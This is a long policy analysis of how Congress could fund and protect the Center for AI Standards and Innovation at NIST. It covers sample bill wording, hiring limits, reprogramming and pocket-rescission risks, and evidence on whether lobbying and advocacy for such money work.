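H.R. 9363 would let the Commerce Department hire up to 15 technical experts for CAISI outside the usual civil service rules and pay each up to the vice president's salary. That would help with Kratsios's recruiting problem, but 15 experts would be only a tenth of a 150-person office. Obernolte also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the limit, since nobody knew the right number. S. 3952 would also expand this kind of special hiring.

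Appropriators would have trouble filling this gap themselves, because changing hiring rules counts as legislation, which House rules also bar from regular appropriations bills unless the House waives the objection. If no authorization passes, CAISI might have $100 million but be unable to offer competitive salaries to the people it most needs. It could borrow staff from other agencies or universities for a year or two. It could also contract with outside testers, though many of the best ones have worked for the companies whose models they would test.

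Even with good salaries, hiring takes time. If CAISI hired eight people a month, it would need about 19 months to reach 150 employees. Starting with no staff, it would average 52 employees in the first year and spend about $16 million on them, instead of the $45 million a year that a full staff would cost.

The rest wouldn't necessarily go to waste. The U.S. House bill would keep NIST's research money available until NIST spends it. Congress can also set a deadline, and it sometimes sets different ones for programmes in the same account. According to KFF, the Senate's FY2027 bill for the State Department gives most global health programmes two years, HIV money five years and some vaccine funding only one. Three years would suit CAISI, because it would have time to hire carefully but couldn't hold the money indefinitely.

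Appropriators looking for savings can easily cut large unspent balances. A request for about $50 million in the first year, rising to $100 million once the staff is in place, might therefore be wiser. This would also cut the first offset from $90 million to $40 million. But Congress would have to approve the second increase separately, and it might not.

### Sample bill text

The wording in this table is invented, but its form follows NIST's paragraph in the House bill. The six pieces form one continuous passage, which would go in the research account. That account's total would rise from $1 billion to $1.09 billion if the subcommittee found the offset outside NIST.

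| Wording | What it does |
|---|---|
| "Provided, That of the amounts appropriated under this heading, not less than $100,000,000, to remain available until September 30, 2029, shall be for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation or any successor office," | Sets a legal minimum and a three-year deadline. "Successor office" keeps the money in place if the name changes. |
| "for testing advanced artificial intelligence models for capabilities that could cause serious harm, for research on keeping such models reliable and under human control, and for protecting such models from theft or tampering," | Lists the work the money can pay for. |
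| "and shall not be for research that primarily improves the performance of such models:" | Stops NIST from counting general AI research as safety work. |
| "Provided further, That not more than $50,000,000 of such amount may be for contracts, grants and agreements with other Federal agencies:" | Allows outside help but keeps at least half the money for CAISI's own staff and costs. |
| "Provided further, That such amount may not be transferred for any other purpose:" | Prevents NIST from moving the money to other programmes. |
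| "Provided further, That the Director shall submit a spending plan to the Committees on Appropriations within 45 days of enactment of this Act, and every six months shall report the amounts committed, staff hired and models tested." | Shows appropriators early whether NIST is using the money. |

Some of this wording has close precedents in bills Congress has drafted. The House's CJS bill and the draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) both reserve "not less than $16,400,000" for the same trade enforcement work. The ban on transfers copies the sentence that protects the earmarks in NIST's research account. The House bill gives that protection to a university's $1 million project but not to CAISI.

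The reporting requirement is the part most likely to draw an objection on the House floor, because it gives an official a new duty. Appropriators could move it to the committee report, where NIST would probably still follow it. The 45-day deadline comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, which sets the same deadline for agencies' operating plans. The committee uses those plans as a baseline for judging later requests to move money.

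H.R. 9363 would require a yearly report too, covering CAISI's budget, goals and staff shortages. But that report would go to the House Science and Senate Commerce Committees, which don't write the CJS bill. H.R. 9363 would also stop CAISI from publishing a company's information without its consent, so a public report might have to give totals instead of naming the models that failed.

### A protected line or flexible funding

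The sample text would stop NIST's leaders from spending CAISI's money on something else, even for good reasons. CAISI's recent history supports this protection: the "up to $10 million" wording for FY2024 and FY2026 set no minimum, and the office's budget stayed level while models became much more capable. A legal minimum would also give companies and job applicants more reason to believe the office will still exist next year.

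A dedicated line can protect a programme from its own agency, but it does not necessarily protect it from Congress, because a visible line is easy to cut. Congress gave the Technology Modernization Fund, a dedicated fund for replacing old government computer systems, $100 million in FY2018, then $25 million a year for three years, and a further $1 billion in 2021. In FY2024 Congress took back $100 million, and both chambers now propose only $5 million, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). The fund differs from CAISI in that agencies are supposed to repay some of the money.

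A rigid budget line could also put money in the wrong place. In November 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill that would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency, before releasing them. If Congress passed it, the NSA would run some of the most important tests. CAISI might then need fewer testers of its own, or might need money for joint work. The sample text allows for either outcome because it forbids transfers only for other purposes and permits agreements with other agencies.

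It seems best for Congress to protect the total and its purpose but leave other spending decisions to CAISI's director. Separate minimums for cyber, biological and control research would guarantee each subject a share, but appropriators would have to guess in the spring which danger will matter most 18 months later. The director would know more by then, and Congress could check the director's choices through the six-monthly reports.

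A member who can't get $100 million could use the same wording with a smaller number. A minimum of $27 million would match the lower of the two figures for the administration's request. It would need an offset of about $17 million, or 2% of NIST's own research budget.

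## Whether the money is spent as Congress intended

Even if Congress sets a legal minimum for CAISI's funding, the money isn't available to hire testers as soon as the president signs the bill. The White House must first release it, the Commerce Department must plan how to use it, and NIST must commit it to salaries and contracts. A $10 million office can lose money or most of a year during these steps without a vote in Congress.

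### From signature to payroll

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) releases each account's money through an *apportionment*, a document that sets how much the agency may commit and sometimes when or for what. The agency then *obligates* the money by hiring someone, signing a contract or awarding a grant. If the money has a deadline, whatever the agency hasn't obligated by then expires and can't pay for anything new.

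The FY2026 CJS act requires the Commerce Department to send the Appropriations Committees a spending plan within 45 days of enactment, according to the text appropriators released as U.S. Congress' *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026). President Trump signed the act on 23 January, so the plan was due by 9 March. In late March, with the fiscal year almost half over, NIST was still waiting for the executive branch to approve its part of the plan, according to advisory committee minutes published by NIST (2026). A timeline that Gates and Szakal presented in June still included this review, though the timeline may have listed it only as a past step.

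The delay needn't have stopped CAISI's existing work. NIST had stopgap money until January, and its research account had started the year with $75.8 million in uncommitted money from earlier years, according to an OMB release file (2026). But managers who don't know their budget tend to put off hiring and signing contracts, and a new programme would have had no money left from earlier years.

NIST's research money has no deadline, because the act makes it available "until expended". A delay therefore sets back CAISI's work but doesn't by itself make it lose the money. Large unspent balances are still risky, because Congress can take them back. The same act took back $60 million from the Economic Development Administration, another Commerce agency, and required the cut to come from earlier years' money that had no expiry date.

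### Moving money inside NIST

An agency can move money between accounts (a *transfer*) or between activities within one account (a *reprogramming*). The FY2026 act bans transfers unless an appropriations act allows them. Reprogramming is the bigger risk for CAISI because CAISI shares an account with NIST's other laboratories.

Section 505 of the act restricts reprogramming. NIST must notify the Appropriations Committees 30 days before using reprogrammed money to:

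- start or eliminate a programme;
- relocate an office or its employees;
- reorganise or rename an office;
- cut a programme's funding or staff by 5%;
- increase an existing programme by more than $500,000 or 5%, whichever is less.

MeriTalk described these changes as needing Congress's approval, but the text requires only notice. According to Federal Budget IQ's summary, the rules also direct agencies to abide by the committees' decisions. That instruction probably comes from the explanatory statement, so it wouldn't have the force of law. But NIST would break the law if it spent the money without giving notice.

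For CAISI, the 5% threshold depends on what counts as the programme. If CAISI is a programme of its own, NIST must give notice before cutting $500,000. If the programme is all of NIST's AI work, which has $55 million, the threshold is $2.75 million, and NIST could move more than a quarter of CAISI's budget to another AI project without giving notice. The act doesn't settle this, but appropriators could do so at no cost by stating that section 505 applies to CAISI separately.

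The act protects some other programmes much better. For NASA's science missions and the National Science Foundation's education programmes, it sets the amounts in the explanatory statement's tables as legal minimums. In NIST's research account, only the earmarks have comparable protection.

Section 505 may also not cover the easiest way to shrink an office, which is to leave posts empty when people quit. Suppose CAISI has 20 employees costing $300,000 a year each, and four leave and aren't replaced. CAISI would lose a fifth of its staff and NIST would save $1.2 million a year, but if NIST didn't move the money to anything else, it could argue that it hadn't reprogrammed any.

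### What CAISI has actually spent

The public record doesn't clearly show how much of its $10 million a year CAISI has used. The $10 million and $11 million figures in budget documents are plans or limits, not obligations, and a search found no figure for obligations. The obvious place to check is NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, which has tables of direct obligations for the research account and may list CAISI or NIST's AI programme separately. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether CAISI needs more money, more people or just faster approval to use what it has.

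Turnover is better documented. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, leaving NIST's director, Arvind Raman, to oversee the office, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST had also lost staff elsewhere. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported fewer than 40 layoffs at NIST during Commerce Department cuts in October 2025. Separately, the head of NIST's Computer Security Division left along with two other senior officials and roughly ten of the division's staff, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

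These losses matter to CAISI even if none of the people who left worked there, because it relies on experts elsewhere in NIST. An official in NIST's information technology laboratory told CyberScoop that the office had moved its remaining resources to fewer priorities, and that emerging technologies and the administration's own priorities came first. The losses therefore don't necessarily mean that NIST neglected AI.

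By 30 September 2026, the last day of the fiscal year, a NIST staffing page listed two of CAISI's teams, including the one that assesses frontier models, as "not hiring at this time" (NIST, 2026). The page gives no reason. The teams may have been full, or NIST may have lacked money or permission to hire. A larger appropriation from Congress would help if the obstacle was money, but would do little if NIST wasn't allowed to hire.

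Money can also go to the right office and still not produce what Congress expected. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing results from its tests of frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). If the reports were right, CAISI could have spent all of the money on testing, as the FY2026 statement intended, without researchers or the public seeing the results. Limits on reprogramming would not apply because no money would have been moved.

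### The Impoundment Control Act

The executive branch *impounds* money when it delays or refuses to spend what Congress has provided. President Nixon impounded money for many domestic programmes he disliked. He lost every case that courts decided on the merits, including a unanimous Supreme Court decision on money for sewage treatment, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *“Pocket Rescissions” Are Illegal*. Congress responded to his impoundments with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974.

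The act lets a president hold money back in two ways, and both require a message to Congress. A *deferral* delays spending for a limited set of reasons, which don't include disliking a programme, as Bobby Kogan, a former OMB adviser, pointed out in Talking Points Memo's *Russ Vought Insists He Has a Neat Trick to Override Congress*. A *rescission request* asks Congress to cancel the money permanently. The president can freeze the money for 45 days of continuous session while Congress considers the request, and senators can't filibuster the rescission bill. If Congress doesn't pass the bill in time, the president must release the money. If he refuses, the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's auditor (GAO), can sue, as the Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) explains.

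Presidents can get cuts by asking Congress to rescind funds under the Impoundment Control Act. In July 2025, after a public argument and votes in both chambers, Trump signed a law cancelling about $9 billion. It was the first successful use of the procedure since 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025).

### Pocket rescissions

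A *pocket rescission* is a request to cancel funding that arrives so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days are up. Congress can normally reject a request by doing nothing, but in this case, if it does nothing, the money goes unspent, as the president wanted.

On 29 August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid that would expire on 30 September. Aid recipients had already sued. A district judge ordered the administration to commit the money and rejected its argument that the late request excused it from doing so, and an appeals court refused to suspend the order, according to a case summary by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. Chief Justice John Roberts paused the order on 9 September, and on 26 September, four days before the money expired, the Supreme Court suspended the order while the case continued.

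The administration argued that the act lets it freeze money for 45 days after asking Congress to rescind it, and that nothing obliges it to release the money if the money expires first. GAO holds that the president has to release the money in time for agencies to use it unless Congress has approved the cut. A SCOTUSblog commentary called the administration's reading "utterly implausible". The act doesn't explicitly cover requests made with fewer than 45 days left, but GAO's reading seems much stronger. On the administration's reading, a president could cancel almost any expiring appropriation by waiting until August to make the request, and requiring Congress to approve rescissions would have had little point.

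The Supreme Court left open which reading was right. It found that the government had made "a sufficient showing" that the Impoundment Control Act bars private groups from bringing this kind of suit. It also gave weight to the president's role in foreign affairs and called its decision a "preliminary view", CBS News reported. If the Court keeps to that view, the Comptroller General may be the main person who can enforce the act in court.

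Trump used the tactic again on 25 September 2026, this time mostly against domestic programmes. He cancelled about $810 million, including $567 million for services to refugees and other migrants, according to CBS News' *Trump cancels nearly $1 billion in spending approved by Congress*. The House had already left Washington and was not due back until November. Senator Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, called the move illegal and said OMB appeared to have withheld the money for months to make it possible.

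GAO declared the new cancellation illegal four days later. According to Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending approved*, the cuts covered 11 accounts and included a business development initiative for minority entrepreneurs. This initiative is apparently the Commerce Department's Minority Business Development Agency. Its $50 million came from the same FY2026 bill as CAISI's money but had to be committed within the year.

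Several states, a group of housing organisations and an association of education grant recipients sued. As of 2 October, the judge in the housing case, which concerns $56 million in counselling grants, had paused the cancellation deadline and asked the administration to respond, according to Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026). No court had yet decided whether the 2026 cancellation was legal. These cases don't involve foreign affairs, so the administration can no longer use one of its arguments, but it can still argue that the plaintiffs have no right to sue.

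Congress has done less than the courts. Republican leaders rejected a proposal to ban rescission requests in the last quarter of the fiscal year, according to a Politico article quoted in The UnPopulist's *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services*. Representative Brendan Boyle, the top Democrat on the House Budget Committee, introduced a bill that would make OMB release money at least 90 days before it expires, which for most one-year money would be by 2 July. Congress could attach a similar rule to a spending bill, but Trump would have to sign it or both chambers would have to override his veto.

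Even a win in court could come too late to restart a programme that has lost its staff. *Federal Spending Will Be the Next Big Separation-of-Powers Fight* (Cedarbaum, 2026) also warns that relying on courts may increase judges' power over spending as much as Congress's, and argues that Congress must defend its own authority.

### How exposed AI safety money is

A pocket rescission wouldn't work well against CAISI under the current wording, because NIST's research money never expires. Trump could freeze it in September, but if Congress didn't approve the cut he would have to release it later, and NIST could still use it. Other possible sources of AI safety funding are more exposed:

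| FY2026 money | Available until | Exposed to a pocket rescission? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's research account | NIST spends it | No |
| NSF's research account (most of it) | 30 September 2027 | Yes, in late summer 2027 |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, $141 million | 30 September 2026 | Yes, until it expired |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, $94 million | The bureau spends it | No |

This is a reason to reconsider the three-year deadline in the sample text for a $100 million line. The deadline would stop CAISI from hoarding money, but it would also let a president cancel any unspent money in the last weeks before it. Keeping NIST's usual "until expended" wording and requiring regular reports on the balance looks safer while the legality of pocket rescissions is unsettled.

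The bigger danger for CAISI is quiet delay. OMB could release the money slowly, or NIST could leave jobs open, and either could give an ordinary administrative reason. It would also be hard to find a plaintiff. The plaintiffs in the 2026 cases had lost grants or expected to lose them, while CAISI's budget mostly supports a federal office. A university waiting for an earmark would probably have a better case than someone who only wanted CAISI to test more models.

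### What a member can do afterwards

The FY2026 act gives Congress several ways to check how the money is spent, but most provide information to the Appropriations Committees. A member who is on neither committee will usually need a colleague there to share it.

| Tool | Legal force | Weakness for CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Spending plan within 45 days | Yes | Need only be as detailed as the FY2024 plan |
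| Notice 30 days before reprogramming | Yes | Committees can object but not veto; threshold unclear |
| Quarterly reports on balances | Yes | Show NIST's whole research account, not CAISI |
| Inspector general audits of grants and contracts | Conditional | Don't cover staff costs |
| GAO legal decision | Not binding | GAO would have to sue to force release |
| Hearings and letters | None by themselves | Officials can give vague answers |
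| Wording in next year's act | Yes, once enacted | Takes effect months later |

Section 513 requires inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, to audit grants and contracts and report to Congress every 180 days. But its last paragraph delays these requirements until OMB determines that similar rules apply across the government. Inspectors general can still choose to audit CAISI under their general powers, and a member of Congress can ask them to.

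Hearings have no legal force, but they may be the fastest way to get the missing figures. At the spring hearing on NIST's budget, a subcommittee member could ask how much of CAISI's FY2026 money NIST had obligated by 30 September, how many posts were empty and who had to approve new hires. An official who didn't know could promise a written answer, and the subcommittee would have it before drafting the next bill. A member could ask the same questions in a letter like Budd's, but officials can ignore a letter more easily, especially one from a single member with no say over their budget.

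If the answers are bad, appropriators can write stronger terms into the next act, using the FY2026 package for models. For example, the package required the government to pay the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, its full annual sum at the start of the fiscal year. A similar clause for CAISI, invented here for illustration, could read: "Provided further, That the Office of Management and Budget shall apportion such amount in full not later than 30 days after the date of enactment of this Act." OMB would then have a legal deadline, and GAO could more easily show that a delay was unlawful.

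The package also limited the office that oversees the Army Corps of Engineers' civil projects to 75% of its $7 million until it delivered a report and a work plan. Appropriators shouldn't hold back CAISI's own money this way, since an administration that wanted to weaken CAISI could do so by not sending the report. It would make more sense to hold back part of the Commerce Secretary's office budget until the department submitted CAISI's spending plan, because a delay would then leave the officials responsible for it short of money.

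## What advocacy for this money achieves

Few members of Congress would think to ask about CAISI's budget on their own, so someone outside Congress usually has to raise it. Researchers, companies and campaign groups do this every year, and they spend very little compared with the sums they seek. It is hard to tell whether their efforts change the budget.

### How groups ask

A group seeking money for CAISI normally starts with a member's personal staff, usually the legislative assistant who handles science or technology. It helps to bring one page listing the account, the amount and the wording the group wants in the bill or report, because the aide can copy these into the committee's database. The group then tries to meet the subcommittee's staff, who write the draft and will want to know where the money would come from and whether NIST could spend it.

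Coalition letters mostly support requests that members have already made. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that has led much of the campaign for CAISI, sent its FY2027 letter to House appropriators on 21 April 2026. The CJS subcommittee had stopped accepting members' requests more than five weeks earlier. The letter could still influence the draft, which the full committee approved three weeks later, but it couldn't replace a member's request.

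Groups also choose signatories who will appeal to the people in power. Americans for Responsible Innovation organised a letter in which more than 20 technology founders and executives supported the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and shared computing for researchers. It described both as "squarely on the pro-innovation side".

### Three letters about NIST

The campaign for NIST's AI budget has produced at least three coalition letters. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) announced the first, which asked Congress to fund NIST's full AI request for FY2025. The second, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), went to Senate appropriators. The third is the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*.

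| Letter | Signatories | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024, for FY2025 | More than 80 | Full funding of NIST's AI request | A full-year stopgap with no new AI instructions |
| May 2025, for FY2026 | 24 | $47.7 million more for NIST's research account | At least $55 million for NIST's AI work, of which up to $10 million for CAISI |
| April 2026, for FY2027 | 26 | An increase, with no sum | Undecided as of 4 December 2026 |

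The 2025 letter's signatories included the AI company Anthropic, Carnegie Mellon University, the Future of Life Institute and several privacy or civil rights groups. The letter took its figure of $47.7 million from NIST's March 2024 budget request, made under President Biden. The Trump administration's first outline for FY2026 had a single line for NIST and didn't mention AI, so the signatories were asking Congress to grant a request that the new administration had not repeated.

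The advocates didn't get the money they asked for. CAISI's maximum stayed at $10 million, and NIST's budget for its own research fell by $13 million. Some of the $55 million for AI may have been new, but if so, the money came from NIST's other research.

ARI's announcement of the result was more positive. MacKenzie described a "major increase" for NIST, from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion, and mentioned that ARI had led a letter requesting more money for NIST. But about $663 million of the $690 million increase was for earmarks, which the letter hadn't requested.

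The letter may still have helped to protect what CAISI had, but this is hard to show because so many others were defending NIST at the same time. CASC (2026), a coalition of academic computing centres, published a thank-you letter to the appropriators from seven organisations that represent more than 310,000 people in computing. In a later letter, the Office of Rep. Foushee said that Congress rejected the president's cuts because they conflicted with its own priorities. If both parties already wanted to save NIST, ARI's 24 signatures probably made little difference to NIST's total funding. They are more likely to have affected the wording on CAISI, which fewer people were watching.

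The largest coalition got the least, since Congress never passed a regular bill that year. No number of signatures would have fixed that.

Organisations and companies, not members of the House, signed the 2026 letter. They asked Congress to increase the existing funding but didn't say by how much, so the subcommittee's staff had no figure to consider. The letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote about the Bureau of Industry and Security that spring was more useful in this respect, because the group asked Congress to support the president's request "fully", and the request contained a figure. Both committees then proposed large increases for the bureau, though the administration's backing probably explains most of that.

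### What studies of lobbying have measured

The best-known estimate of the returns to lobbying for this kind of money comes from a study of universities. *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2006) compares what universities spent on lobbying with the earmarks they received. A simple comparison could mislead, because a university with better projects might both lobby more and win more. The paper therefore uses *instrumental variables*, a method that relies only on differences in lobbying caused by something that shouldn't affect earmarks directly.

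How much earmark money a university gained from lobbying depended on who represented it in Congress. If its representative sat on the House Appropriations Committee, 10% more lobbying brought 2.8% more earmark money. If it had a senator on the Senate Appropriations Committee, the same increase brought 3.5% more. Universities with neither may have gained something, but many estimates of their gain were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

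Suppose (with invented figures) that a university represented on the House committee spends $100,000 on lobbying and receives $2 million in earmarks. Another $10,000 of lobbying would bring it about $56,000 more in earmarks, or $5.60 for each extra dollar. Its average return would be $20 per dollar, but a university deciding whether to hire another lobbyist should use the $5.60 figure.

The difference between average returns and the return on an additional dollar matters when campaigners quote the 2002 working paper by de Figueiredo and Silverman. The paper estimated average returns of $11 to $36 per lobbying dollar for universities with a member on one of the appropriations committees. But its results didn't rule out that these universities had already lobbied to the point where another dollar would bring in only a dollar. Oddly, most universities with such a representative didn't lobby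 at all.

Those figures are weaker evidence about CAISI than they suggest, because the study measured earmarks from before the 2011 ban and a national testing office gives most members no comparable credit at home. Personal ties can also bring money to a university without much lobbying. Mitch McConnell, for example, directed large FY2026 earmarks to two Kentucky universities, both of which he attended (*Democrats and Republicans approve university earmarks*, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026).

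*The Returns to Lobbying*, a later paper on local governments, cites a New York Times calculation that 44 of them received an average of $18.41 for each dollar they paid one lobbying firm from 2001 to 2006. Two Florida cities among the firm's clients got $13 million in earmarks, while similar cities without lobbyists got none. But this kind of comparison can mislead, because a city may hire a lobbyist when it already has a project that Congress is likely to fund. The university study tried to avoid this problem, and *The Returns to Lobbying* also tries to, using the rise and fall of housing prices. It calls the academic research on lobbying returns "sparse".

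### Who gets the meeting

Lobbying can work only if someone in a congressional office listens. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether donors get a hearing more easily. In the summer of 2013, a liberal campaign group called CREDO Action asked 191 House offices for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. The representatives were all from one party and had not yet cosponsored the bill. In each district, about a dozen of the group's members, all of them campaign donors, had agreed to attend.

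Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into groups of three with similar members. In each group, they randomly picked one office to receive an email describing the visitors as "local campaign donors". The other two received the same email, except that it called the visitors "local constituents". Neither version suggested that the visitors had given to that particular member.

Offices that heard about the donations arranged a meeting with the member or the chief of staff 12.5% of the time (8 of 64), compared with 2.4% (3 of 127) for the others. They arranged a meeting with any senior official 18.8% of the time, compared with 5.5%. The experiment is good evidence of cause and effect because only the description of the visitors differed, but the numbers are small enough that the true effect could be considerably larger or smaller.

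Donor status made little difference to whether the group got any meeting (48% against 43%, a gap that could easily be due to chance). This matters for CAISI because a funding request doesn't usually need the chief of staff. A junior assistant enters it in the database, and ordinary constituents seem to reach staff at that level about as often as donors do. Access to senior staff would help more when the office ranks its requests.

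The study doesn't show that meetings change laws, and Kalla and Broockman say their results reveal little about legislative outcomes. Only nine members cosponsored the bill during the experiment, in equal proportions in the two groups, and several of the nine had never answered the emails.

### Electing someone who will ask

Some people concerned about AI would rather elect a member of Congress who already wants to fund safety work. Neyman (October 2025) made this case in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, about a New York state legislator who was running for the US House. (The RAISE Act is a state law that requires large AI developers to have safety plans and report incidents.) Neyman argued that individual representatives can often influence a small fraction of the $7 trillion budget Congress passes each year, and that one whose first priority was AI safety "could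 plausibly" get $1 billion for it into the budget.

He put the expected gain at about $50 million a year, equivalent to a 5% chance of winning $1 billion each year. He also estimated that each $85,000 donated on the day Bores announced his campaign would raise Bores's chance of being elected by one percentage point. On that basis, he compared having Bores in Congress with other ways to spend $8.5 million.

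The $1 billion figure seems far too high. Most of the $7 trillion is outside the annual appropriations bills, and members of Congress together may have moved less than $1 billion between accounts in the FY2026 CJS bill. The defence bill could absorb $1 billion more easily, but a first-term member without a seat on the subcommittee would be badly placed to get it. Neyman hoped that strong fundraising would help Bores join the House Science Committee, which can authorize AI safety money but can't appropriate it.

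The CAISI funding of 2024 is a better guide to what one supporter can do. Securing up to $10 million took a letter from four senators, a majority leader's support and a willing administration. If a new member had a 20% chance each year of adding $10 million that Congress wouldn't otherwise have provided, the expected gain would be $2 million a year, one twenty-fifth of Neyman's estimate. Ten years in a safe seat would bring that to $20 million, still more than $8.5 million. But Neyman expected federal grants to be less useful than the best private ones.

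His argument doesn't depend only on money, though. He thought Bores could also shape AI laws and might later hold a higher office, such as a cabinet post. Much of the value he saw in the campaign came from these possibilities.

Bores lost the primary on 23 June 2026, with about 35% of the vote to Micah Lasher's 39%, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Political action committees (PACs) that favour AI safety had spent more than $19 million to support him. A PAC funded by investors and executives in the AI industry had spent more than $8 million against him. Neyman had guessed that it might spend about $2 million if it joined the race. One defeat doesn't refute his estimate, since he gave Bores only a 20% chance and was writing about early donations. But the result suggests that a similar calculation should assume much more opposition and less benefit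 from late spending.

Advocacy may also backfire. In *The Flood*, Leicht supports political spending on AI safety but warns that too much of it, spent too narrowly and visibly, can galvanise opponents. He notes that heavy spending by industry has already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI.

Neyman also backed Scott Wiener, a California state senator known for his AI safety bills, and Wiener won. According to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026), Wiener's victory statement mentioned AI after housing, health care, clean energy, transport and several other subjects. In 2025, Neyman was more confident that Bores would keep AI safety a priority than that Wiener would. An early sign of Wiener's priorities will be whether he files a request for CAISI in the spring of 2027, when the House should be collecting requests for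 FY2028, and how high he ranks it.

A member of Congress who asks for this money may not have many allies at first. *What Washington Says About AGI* used AI models to find and score every member's public statements on AI. The models found no substantial statements from 151 members, and few of the others seemed to take seriously the prospect of AI that matches people at most kinds of work. This is weak evidence, because it relies on the models' judgments and members often say in private what they don't say in public. There was no obvious split between the parties. A lack of interest makes it harder to build a majority, but it also makes a member who does ask less likely to duplicate someone else's work.

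### Staff instead of members

The same money could pay for training people to work in Congress. Neyman's "admittedly wild guess" was that a fellowship programme could create one additional career in AI governance for $500,000 to $1 million, so $8.5 million might produce about ten. He thought ten typical careers would be worth less than having Bores in the House.

For appropriations alone, a subcommittee aide may be more useful than a first-term member, because the aide helps write the chair's draft and reads the requests that the member can only submit. But few fellows will get those jobs, and those who do will work for a chair who may not care about AI. A more realistic goal is to have an aide in an ordinary appropriator's office, where the aide can make sure the CAISI request is submitted on time and near the top of the list.

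Donating to candidates can also make it harder to get a federal job, and CAISI needs many of the people who might donate. Donations are public, and Neyman believed that the Trump administration probably held gifts to Democrats against some job applicants. He advised people seriously considering federal jobs to think carefully before giving.

### An expected-value example

An advocate can compare these options by estimating what an effort is worth on average, even if it usually fails. The calculation multiplies four numbers and compares the result with the cost. All the figures here are assumptions:

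- The sum sought is $10 million, for one year.
- The effort raises the chance of getting it by 5 percentage points.
- 60% of the money adds to safety work, and the rest replaces work that NIST or a private funder would have paid for anyway.
- Each added dollar is half as useful as a dollar from a careful private funder of AI safety research.
- The effort costs $100,000, enough to pay an advocate for several months.

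The result is $10 million × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5 = $150,000, or $1.50 of value per dollar spent. The least certain inputs are the change in probability, which nobody has measured for a programme like CAISI, and the usefulness of federal money. The table shows how the value per dollar changes as these two inputs vary.

| Increase in the chance of success | Usefulness 0.1 | Usefulness 0.5 | Usefulness 1 |
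|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $0.06 | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| 5 percentage points | $0.30 | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| 20 percentage points | $1.20 | $6.00 | $12.00 |

The highest figure is 200 times the lowest, and none of the nine combinations is absurd. An advocate with a sponsor on the subcommittee might reasonably assume 20 points, while one with only a letter should probably assume less than 1.

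The value rises if Congress renews the money, and CAISI's $10 million has lasted three years. But the calculation treats federal money as free, which may be reasonable for a donor but not for a taxpayer. If the $10 million comes from other NIST research, the calculation should subtract the value of that research. If that research is worth 10 cents per dollar on the same scale, the effort would be worth $100,000, which is what it cost.

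Cheap efforts are easier to justify. If ARI's 2025 letter cost $20,000 in staff time (another guess), then, using the same shares as above, it would have paid for itself by raising the chance of winning the $47.7 million by only about one in 700. No one could detect an effect that small from the results of three letters. The letters may therefore have been worth writing even though there is no good evidence that they worked.

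### Objections to seeking the money

Some critics doubt that the agencies could spend more money well. The 2025 letter supports this doubt. In it, Americans for Responsible Innovation told senators that many NIST facilities were in disrepair and that researchers were relying on workarounds. An office that can't keep a director or fill its teams may also struggle to spend ten times its budget well. This is a good argument against giving CAISI $100 million in one year. It is a much weaker argument against the $27 million the administration requested, because NIST planned that increase itself and outside contractors could do part of the work while CAISI hires.

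A more serious worry is that the money will serve goals other than safety. In their 2025 letters, advocates wrote about preventing misuse and protecting public safety, and in 2026 they added American "competitiveness" and the administration's priorities. The change was probably sensible politics, but groups that ask for money in those terms will find it harder to complain if NIST spends it on promoting American AI.

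Political control of the results is a related problem. The June letter from Senator Budd's office cited a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had reined in CAISI, a month after CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. Bill text that limits what the money can buy, like the sample for a $100 million line, would partly address this problem. It wouldn't guarantee honest or public results, so advocates should assume each dollar is less useful while the White House can tell CAISI what to publish. Budd is a Republican, which helps because criticism from the president's party is harder to dismiss.

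Companies could also shape the tests to suit themselves. Anthropic signed the 2025 letter, and the business software company Workday and a software industry association signed the 2026 one. A developer benefits if the official test measures dangers that its models already avoid, and CAISI depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. But companies would have even more control if the government had no testers and they checked only themselves. A larger budget would let CAISI rent its own computers and pay experts with no ties to the industry to design some of the tests. It wouldn't give CAISI the power to test a model whose developer refused.

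Some people think advocates should work on regulation instead of funding, because CAISI can find that a model is dangerous but can't stop a company from releasing it. More money wouldn't give it that power without a change in the law. If a group has a realistic chance of getting a binding safety law passed, working on that is probably a better use of its time than seeking another $10 million for tests.

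In most years, most groups don't have a choice between winning money for NIST and winning a law that creates an AI regulator. Congress may take years to pass such a law, while it has to fund NIST every year. A regulator would also need working tests and people who can run them, and developing both from nothing would take years. The two campaigns compete for staff and for the goodwill of members of Congress, but filing a funding request takes only a few weeks in February and March, which leaves most of the year to work on the law.
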